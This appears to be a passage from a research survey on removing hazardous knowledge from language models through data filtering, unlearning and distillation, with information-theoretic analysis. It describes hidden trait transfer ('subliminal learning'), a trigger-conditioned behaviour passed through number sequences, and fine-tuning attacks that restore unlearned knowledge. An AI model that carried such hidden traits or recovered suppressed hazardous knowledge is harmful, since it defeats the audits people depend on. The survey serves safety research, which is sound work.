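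Because computing is so cheap, the data may be the larger obstacle. The documents and test questions for WMDP cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Material on real weapons should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in, though nobody has measured how data quality affects the result. For proteins, most of the data has already been collected in open databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the sequences of dangerous viruses. They found that models need data on a particular family to become good at it, which gives some reason to think that controlling access to the sequences would work.

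## How left-out knowledge survives in the remaining data

Filtering keeps a fact out of a model only if the rest of the training data doesn't give the fact away. Let F be the fact a developer wants to leave out, D the data that remain after filtering, and θ the weights of the model trained on D. Training computes θ from D and from random choices that have nothing to do with F, so by the data-processing inequality

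I(θ; F) ≤ I(D; F)

The model can have information about F only if the remaining data carry some. Any such information is a trace, which the model may pick up. A trace can be a passage that the filter missed, a set of clues from which the fact follows, or a pattern that no human reader would notice.

### Later events in models trained on old text

Language models trained only on old text are natural experiments in filtering. Their developers must exclude everything written after a certain date, and anyone can check the result by asking the model about later events. Social scientists want such models because a modern one, asked to predict a historical event, may repeat the outcome from its training data.

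In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model of this kind, which they released in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. To catch later material, they built a classifier that looks for anachronistic word sequences and used it to filter whole documents.

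Some information about later history remained in the training data. When asked who was US president in 1936 and what laws he signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. The announcement attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the 13-billion version in another. The larger model can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

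Levine and colleagues say later facts can get into the data through modern documents with a wrong date in their records, or through old documents with later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. They don't trace the Roosevelt answer to any particular document, though. They also found that modern AI systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts into the text.

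*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) got further in tracing leaks. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Almost 98% of its 54 billion training tokens come from books in Harvard's library. Librarians had stamped many of these books and added catalogue numbers and donors' names, and digitisation had left web addresses and scraps of HTML in the files. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete all this, along with publishers' and editors' notes. They also built a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so its vocabulary would not come from modern text.

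Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to answer questions, because they usually fine-tune on example answers written by present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues think that deleting modern facts from such answers is not enough, since the wording itself reflects the present. They therefore required every word of an example answer to occur either in the pre-1913 passage it was based on or in a short list of function words such as "the", and used a program to reject answers that broke this rule. Levine and colleagues were less strict and used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. They concede that this made its behaviour less true to the period. After such training, the 7-billion-parameter version responded in listicles.

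Luo and colleagues then tested these models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. They described each event and asked what it was and when it happened. Another AI model graded the answers by two standards. The strict one required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the lenient one required only the detail.

| Model | Events before the cutoff (strict / lenient) | Events after the cutoff (strict / lenient) |
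|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before instruction tuning | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Talkie, after instruction tuning | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before instruction tuning | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |

For TypewriterLM, 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, and 0.6% is seven. These low rates may make the filtering look better than it is, because the models also do poorly on the history they are meant to cover. A model that gets 6.2% of earlier events right would also fail most questions about events that had leaked. It seems fairer to compare each model's rate for later events with its rate for earlier ones. By the lenient standard, the later rate is about 3% of the earlier rate for TypewriterLM and just under 2% for talkie. These ratios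 are rough, since the counts are tiny and a lucky guess can pass as a correct detail.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In an earlier run, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, yet its final strict score for later events is 0.0%. Instruction tuning raised its strict score for earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, which suggests that these tests measure skill at answering questions as well as knowledge of history.

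Two of TypewriterLM's leaks probably come from misdated volumes. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could explain the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. For journals and other serials, the Harvard records may give the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes the new republic was therefore dated 1882, and a volume of the House of Representatives' journal that mentions the Civil Rights Act was dated 1789. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

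This is direct evidence that material gets past careful filters and that models learn from it. A filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues checks the text itself, so a wrong date would not affect it, but their filter still missed some relevant documents. The material that leaked into the history models was mostly isolated facts that each fit into one sentence, so it is weak evidence on whether a whole skill could get through in the same way.

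### French learned from English web pages

GPT-2's French is evidence that a skill can survive data filtering, at least in rudimentary form. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, after removing pages that were not in English (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, or one part in 4,000. Researchers then commonly used about 500 times as much French to train translation systems without paired examples. Some of the French in GPT-2's data came with an English translation. One English page quoted "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and translated it in brackets as "I'm not a fool".

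Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's translation by giving it a few example sentence pairs and then a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired examples scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary. They attribute the higher score into English to GPT-2's strong command of that language. It seems to have recognised enough French words to guess at an English sentence, but not enough to write French.

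The sentence pairs in the prompt can't account for GPT-2's French, because a handful of sentences doesn't contain the vocabulary of a test set. It is less clear how much GPT-2 learned from French phrases quoted in English pages and how much from French pages that the filter had missed, since the study included no second model trained without those pages. The result is worrying for developers of filters, but limited. French made up only one part in 4,000 of the training data, which was enough for a model of 1.5 billion parameters to learn some French, though not to use it well.

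### Facts that follow from scattered clues

A filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact could still leave clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can put such clues together during training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many short documents, each revealing very little. They then asked the models directly about the hidden information, without giving the clues in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing before answering.

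In the best-known experiment, the documents gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The distance to one known city puts the place somewhere on a circle around that city. The distance to a second narrows it down to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which of them is right. Treutlein and colleagues made this harder by adding errors to the distances and using only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The fine-tuned model could nevertheless say that City 50337 was Paris, and it could answer questions about the country and its food. There were five such tasks:

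| Task | What each training document contained | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between a known city and one of five unnamed ones | Which city it was | GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of a coin toss | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the stated probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
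| Functions | An input and output of one of 19 arithmetic functions | The formula | Correct for most simple formulas, weaker for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, without a name | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average |

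Such clues are hard to filter because each one carries so little information. A single coin toss favours the true bias over the alternative by only about 0.04 bits on average, and Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling a 70% bias from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. A filter that checks documents one at a time would not flag any of them.

The models apparently worked out the answers during training rather than while answering. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the clues into a prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. But they made no special effort to help it succeed with prompts, and they didn't let it reason step by step. A model that can reason step by step has another chance to draw the conclusion while answering.

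The experiments made inference easier than it would be in pretraining. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 documents on each unnamed city and nothing irrelevant, and the label "City 50337" marked which clues belonged together. It did badly in the mixture task, which had no such label. It was also unreliable elsewhere and only slightly better than the baseline at combining two functions it had learned. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because these would be much more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both are far behind today's models, so their conclusion is little reassurance now.

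*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on old names for birds sometimes took on the persona of someone from an earlier century. The bird names were evidently enough of a clue to the period for the models to pick up a general manner rather than a fact.

Models trained on old text could show whether inference also works on ordinary human writing. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have tried an easier test, checking whether models that have never read about digital computers can write Python programs after seeing some examples in the prompt. The models solved a few problems, and larger ones solved more. Every correct program was a single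 line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Evidence from filtered models suggests that they don't easily reconstruct what was left out. O'Brien and colleagues' models evidently didn't recover much of the missing biology from the rest of their training data, and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did not readily infer one family of viruses from others. These models were fairly small. Researchers have firmly established that language models can combine clues, but nobody in these studies has seen one rebuild hazardous knowledge from the data that remained after filtering.

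### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Sometimes the remaining facts logically imply the missing one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues examined this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, a model might be required to forget that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who extracts them can deduce that Wyatt is her child, because the data set's rules treat a husband's child as his wife's too.

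Let K be the set of facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning deletes, and R a set of rules of inference. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. Wu and colleagues call a fact k deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

There may be several ways to do this. In the example, deleting either the marriage or the record of who Wyatt's father is would be enough, as long as no other route leads to the same conclusion. But a large family has many other routes, through brothers, sisters, aunts and uncles, and blocking all of them can mean deleting more than ten facts.

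For the test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules such as "if B's mother is A, then B is A's child". They fine-tuned four language models on the facts and tried to make them forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using four unlearning methods. They measured what share of the facts that had to go each attempt deleted, and what share of everything else it kept. When there was more than one smallest set of facts whose deletion would stop the relationship from being deduced, they scored the attempt on the set it came closest to deleting. It was possible to score 100% on both measures.

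Forgetting one target fact meant deleting related facts too. No method deleted at least 80% of these facts in any of the models while keeping at least 80% of the rest. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest, keeping 77% of the rest on average when it deleted at least 80% of the necessary facts. Gradient ascent could delete the target fact alone with little other damage. Deleting the related facts as well mostly damaged the model's knowledge of other family relationships, while its knowledge of jobs, birthplaces and birth years survived better.

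Wu and colleagues applied the rules outside the model, so they measured what a person could deduce from its remaining knowledge, not whether the model draws these conclusions by itself. Such deductions are enough to defeat a deletion request, because the person who made the request doesn't care whether the model or someone else deduces the deleted information.

Filtering training data has the same problem. A developer can leave out any document without risking damage to neighbouring facts in the weights, but they would need to know which combinations of harmless facts imply the harmful one. Wu and colleagues had a complete list of 48 rules, but no such list exists for biology. Even if the developer could find these harmless facts, they are likely to be things a useful model should know, so leaving them out would make the model less useful.

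### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Training data can also carry information that seems unrelated to their content. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure, as Nief and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

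The preference usually passes only when teacher and student start from the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in Cloud and colleagues' work it did not pass between different models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The lists therefore contain information that is usable by a close relative of the teacher but not by other readers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this view. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times in another, which suggests that the signal depends on details of the weights and not on meaning. The paper also warns that the usual ways of auditing training data would not detect the signal.

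In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is an artifact of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular way to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the addition, and the rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports transfer only with low-rank training, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

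The effect depends less on LoRA than this suggests, although LoRA makes it appear with much less data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. Repeating a small set of lists many times was no substitute for new ones.

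Another finding by Nief and colleagues is still evidence that the effect is fragile. A student model that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 13% without those instructions. The original model named wolves in 9% of answers.

For filtering, the transfer of skills matters more than the transfer of favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, discarding anything related to counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while in a similar comparison, answers from a teacher without this training made no difference. They also tested a skill the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. Training on the teacher's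 text taught the student to reply in the right format, with four whole numbers, but the numbers explained none of the variation in the correct answers. The student learned part of the skill only when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words at each step, which ordinary text doesn't include.

### Text written by people

People don't share weights with a language model, so the text they write lacks the main condition for subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models with different origins. For a model trained from scratch on human writing, subliminal learning is probably negligible compared with missed passages and clues.

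This kind of transfer matters more as developers add text written by other models to their training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that preferences for particular animals also passed through eight other kinds of fine-tuning data, including lists of names and minerals, mathematical reasoning and summaries, although the strength varied a lot. With summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly and one for giraffes not at all. A developer who filters the human-written data and then fine-tunes on text from a related model can't rely on reading that text to find out what it passes on.

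Some apparent cases of hidden transfer may be due to material that a filter missed. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model that favored the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and an AI judge removed every answer in which it detected any sign of that preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they were unrelated to the teacher. Later investigators found that these answers contained subtle hints, which people and AI judges could often identify.

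The closest case to ordinary filtering is one in which nobody writes anything new. Feng and colleagues took existing pairs of answers, such as posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, in which one answer r⁺ is preferred to another, r⁻. They scored each pair by how much an instruction s to love owls increased a model's leaning towards the preferred answer to prompt p:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

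Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer. The researchers kept the pairs with the highest scores and trained the same model on them, without the instruction. Under some training settings, but not all, the model then mentioned owls in its stories more often. The posts had been written before the experiment, so the preference was passed on only through the choice of which pairs to keep.

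Developers who filter training data also use a model to choose which documents to keep, so the selection itself could in principle carry information. But the owl experiment selected much more aggressively than a filter for hazardous knowledge does. It kept only the top 5% of positively scored Stack Exchange pairs, while O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter kept more than 91% of all documents. The owl experiment also scored the pairs with the student model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter was separate from the models they trained.

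## Whether the three failures are the same failure

It is tempting to explain the disappointments of debiasing, unlearning and filtering in the same way: engineers hid information from one test and mistook that for removing it. Spelled out, this explanation has three premises:

1. Engineers judge success by a narrow test.
2. The information is still there after the system passes that test.
3. A different test recovers it.

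No study discussed so far tests all three practices against these premises, so the comparison in the table is an inference from separate experiments.

| Premise | Debiasing | Unlearning | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test | Yes: the adversary's accuracy | Yes: the model's answers, or its error on the forget set | Only for the documents, which a classifier sorts |
| Information remains | Yes, in the representation | Mostly, in the weights | Not in the weights, apart from what traces supplied |
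| Another test recovers it | Yes: a new probe | Yes: training on other facts | Not so far: the training that restores the knowledge also supplies it |

Debiasing fits the explanation well. The probe that beat Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had the same design as the adversary, and changing the design gives an attacker another advantage. Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, adversarial training minimises the information usable by predictors in the adversary's own family. They then trained encoders on three data sets common in fairness research, each time against one kind of neural network, and attacked the debiased features with other kinds. The features usually leaked least to the kind of network they had been trained against.

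Unlearning fits almost as well. Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of at least 88% support the second and third premises, although two of their methods seemed to remove most of the facts a model had learned in fine-tuning.

Filtered models don't fit the claim that the three failures are the same. O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs in several ways, including fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which restored biology knowledge in a circuit-broken model but not in the filtered ones. The filtered models learned the subject only when the training text taught it. One can still defend the claim by applying it to the training data instead of the model, but there is a reason filtered weights behave differently.

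### What the final weights depend on

Return to the two imagined worlds in which the WHO's founding year, Y, is 1948 or 1949. A developer filters the training text and trains a model from random starting weights. The bound on traces applies here too: the final weights θ can hold no more information about the year than the remaining data D, or

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

If the year can't be inferred from D, it can't be inferred from the weights either, so no probe, jailbreak or fine-tuning on other subjects will recover it.

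The bound also helps when the filter is imperfect. If one damaged scan survives in D and shows the correct year with 75% probability, the data carry about 0.19 bits about the year, and nobody who inspects the weights can guess the year correctly more than 75% of the time.

The bound holds only if D includes everything that shaped the model. A network that starts from someone else's pretrained weights inherits whatever they contain, which is how Jang's retrained control could still use features for birds. D must also include any text added in fine-tuning. Choosing which version to release can add information too. If the developer saves eight versions during training and picks the one with the worst score on a test of the forbidden facts, that choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is negligible for a whole subject but more than enough for one founding year.

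The same reasoning gives no guarantee for an unlearned model. Unlearning starts from weights already trained on text that states the year, and it usually uses a forget set that also contains it. The inequality then guarantees only that the unlearned model has no more information than the original weights and the forget set together, which contain the full bit. Any removal has to come from the procedure itself, and a procedure that pushes a model away from the correct answer may encode that answer in the weights in another form.

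Debiasing faces a different obstacle. Here the relevant inequality is

I(h(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

where X is a new customer's letter and Z is her gender. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how anyone trained the encoder h. An encoder that had never learned anything about gender could still pass on the phrase "maternity leave", so the encoder has to discard the information again for every letter. To do this it needs to know how gender shows up in letters. LEACE, for example, stores the directions that correlate with the attribute so that it can delete them. A good debiasing system may therefore hold *more* information about gender in its weights than a bad one, whereas filtering aims for weights that hold none. This contrast is an inference from the definitions, and none of the papers on debiasing draws it.

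### Knowledge that a model can work out

The bound on filtered models has a large gap, because mutual information doesn't account for what can be computed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with the rules of a game and a simple learning algorithm. It saw no human games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. By the usual measures of information it learned next to nothing, since the rules already determine which moves are good. By the same measures, mathematicians learn next to nothing when they derive theorems from axioms.

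When applied to filtering, the bound is strong for some kinds of knowledge and uninformative for others. The WHO's founding year could have been different, so a model can't work it out from text that doesn't reveal it, however long it reasons. But the rules of chess determine the best move in a position, so that move has zero entropy. Its mutual information with anything is therefore also zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 however well the model plays. A developer could delete every recorded chess game and still end up with a strong player, provided the rules remain and the model has enough computing time to practise.

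Most hazardous knowledge probably lies between these extremes. The properties of a molecule follow from physics, but working them out may be far beyond what a model can do. The results of past experiments that nobody could work out by reasoning are closer to the founding year. Neither Finzi and colleagues nor the filtering studies sort hazards by whether a model could derive them, and the boundary would move as models became better at reasoning.

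The bound doesn't hold for usable information, because computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, and training a network is also computation. A trained model can give an answer that a human reader couldn't piece together from clues scattered through the data, as happened when GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. So usable information about Y can increase even though I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y) still holds.

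Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much can be learned from data with limited computing power. It is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the computing budget. A rough estimate is the area between the training-error curve and its final level. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, regardless of the task, so a developer couldn't tell from a high value whether that structure includes the one skill the filter was supposed to exclude.

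### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues found that a bilingual model could imitate an English-only one almost perfectly and still relearn Korean quickly. If the history of the weights matters this much, moving an unlearned model's behaviour into weights without that history should help. They tried this next using distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network gives to possible next words. The teacher was an unlearned model, and the student had the same design but random starting weights.

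They did this after three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and one that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on unwanted text. Each time, they trained the student on the unwanted skill for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. Students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were about as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where unlearning had already worked poorly. The teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method.

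A distilled student can be seen as a kind of filtered model whose training data are the teacher's outputs. This reading is an inference, but it explains the result. If suppression is complete in the teacher's outputs, the suppressed material is absent from the student, because the student gets nothing else from the teacher. But the student also learns from the text on which it imitates the teacher, and Lee and colleagues used unlabelled text that included the unwanted material. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that the student is clean. The evidence that it is clean is that it relearns the material slowly.

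Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. Resistance to relearning rose with α, and so did the cost of the repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This gradual trade-off is awkward for anyone who thinks of removal as all or nothing. By the definition in terms of mutual information, a half-erased fact has not been removed, yet it may take much more work to restore.

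The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues used Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, set α = 0.25, and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation, which seems likely but is untested at that scale.

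A student model can also learn things from a teacher's outputs that don't appear in them. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher that contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested the transfer of knowledge more directly. Teachers that had trained on exam questions produced text on other subjects, and a student trained on that text improved from 29.29% to 35.86% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The most widely used version of GPQA has 198 questions, so this may be a gain of only 13 answers. Another student improved from 50% to 57.25% on an easier science test.

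Unlike an unlearned teacher, these teachers could freely express what they had learned. Hidden transfer is most consistent between models with a shared origin, so it is less of a concern for a student with random starting weights than for UNDO's student, which is a damaged copy of its teacher. UNDO also trains the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities, which Dubiński and colleagues found can strengthen hidden transfer. Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would probably have caught a large leak of this kind, but not a small one.

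### Deleting the part of the network that learned

Another way to cross the line between unlearning and filtering is to let the model learn the unwanted material but control where it goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for it. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which let a transformer relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the rest of the layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

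- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text passes through the whole network and can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

If there were no unlabelled text and the rule covered every weight, deletion after training would be equivalent to filtering. The surviving weights would depend only on harmless text and chance, so the bound would apply to them even though the full model had learned everything. Shilov and colleagues don't present their method this way, but the equivalence follows from the rules above. Deletion after training can therefore match filtering if the developer plans for it from the start.

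The equivalence fails when some text is unlabelled, which is also when the method is useful. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

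For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used their method to remove its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an unfiltered model's error on biology. This took 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as after a strict filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Retraining took 85 million tokens after a filter for biology alone, and 13 million after RMU. Their method used about 5 or 6% more computing. The models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, so the comparison is based on how well they predicted words in biology articles.

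*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar on mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. Each layer of these models has many small subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, the model learns to process ordinary text without them, and the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

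REX combines deletion with RMU, so its results allow a comparison of the two within one model. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions that included no life science. Chance accuracy is 25%.

| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
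| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deleting the new experts | 62.9% | Not reported |
| Deleting them, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but with the experts put back for fine-tuning and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

After deletion and RMU, fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 63.0%, almost exactly where deletion alone had left it. Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the suppression but not the removal. Intern-S2, another of the three models, showed the same pattern, with 64.3% after deletion alone and 64.6% after deletion, RMU and fine-tuning. This interpretation goes beyond what Jin and colleagues claim, and it doesn't fit every case. The third model, Gemma 4, recovered only to 55.7%, well below its 70.2% after deletion alone, and on cybersecurity questions all three models stayed below their deletion-only scores.

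The table also shows that deleting the experts removed only about a third of Qwen's lead over guessing. The rest came from weights that pretraining had shaped long before. Yet returning the experts to the cleaned model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they must hold much of the same knowledge or a way to reach it. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is stored in the experts. It seems to be stored in both places, which is why a model is harder to clean if it learned the material before anyone planned to delete it.

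Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8% figure, but only the developer can obtain it, because it requires the deleted experts. The row that ends at 63.0% better represents someone who downloads the public model and trains it further.

### Suppression that outlasts filtering

So far, the harder a method is to undo, the less the final weights seem to depend on the unwanted material. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER is an exception. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which trained the model to predict them badly. The extra steps added about 2% to the compute.

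They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model's error on such papers. At 1.03 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The model with word-level filtering needed about twice as many as the document-filtered model, and the one with filtering followed by RMU needed about 1.5 times as many. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, and was only a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. On medical exam questions, though, the DETER model had no advantage over the model with word-level filtering by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning.

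The bound doesn't cover a model trained with DETER, because that model's weights depend on the removed documents. A model trained to make accurate medical text unlikely may have learned a good deal about which medical text is accurate. It could therefore contain more information about medicine than the filtered model and still be slower to teach. Whether it does is unknown, because Glarou and Jaggi leave the question of residual knowledge to future work. Applying Deeb and Roger's test to medical facts would help answer that question.

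Another of their experiments shows how a narrow test can mislead. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and DETER normally keeps one set for learning and another for suppression. When both shared one set in a model with 113 million parameters, error on medical prediction rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Almost all of the additional damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the total fine-tuning needed was about the same, at 1.62 times the filtered model's for the shared set and 1.66 times for separate sets. Choosing by the scores before fine-tuning would have favored the shared set, which did more harm to biology and added no resistance.

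DETER shows that suppression can make a skill at least as hard to restore as filtering does. It doesn't show that suppression removes information. Restoring the skill is also still very cheap, since 2.09 million tokens for a model of this size should cost well under a dollar at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used.

### One formula for erasure and unlearning

The strongest theoretical support for a single account comes from Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*. They write attribute erasure and data unlearning as the same problem, which is to choose a model that minimises

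(1 − λ) · (loss of useful information) + λ · I(S′; Z)

S′ is whatever an auditor gets to examine, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much secrecy matters compared with usefulness. For erasure, Z is an attribute such as gender. For data unlearning, Z is a hidden coin toss that decides whether a test input comes from the data to be retained or from a mixture of those data and the data to be forgotten. The model passes if nobody can tell from its outputs which way the coin fell.

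An auditor can check this with the released model and the original data, without training a second model for comparison as the retraining standard requires. Xu and Strohmer also prove that a model that passes and still performs well on the retained data produces outputs close to those of a retrained model. The proof assumes that the retrained model also performs well and treats the two sources alike.

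However, for data unlearning the audit examines the output, and information can be in the weights without reaching the output, as it was in Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. The formula therefore covers both practices partly because it applies the same limited test to both. That test is good when outputs are all that anyone will see, but it would be a poor guide to a model with published weights, because S′ would then have to be the weights themselves, which are much harder to audit.

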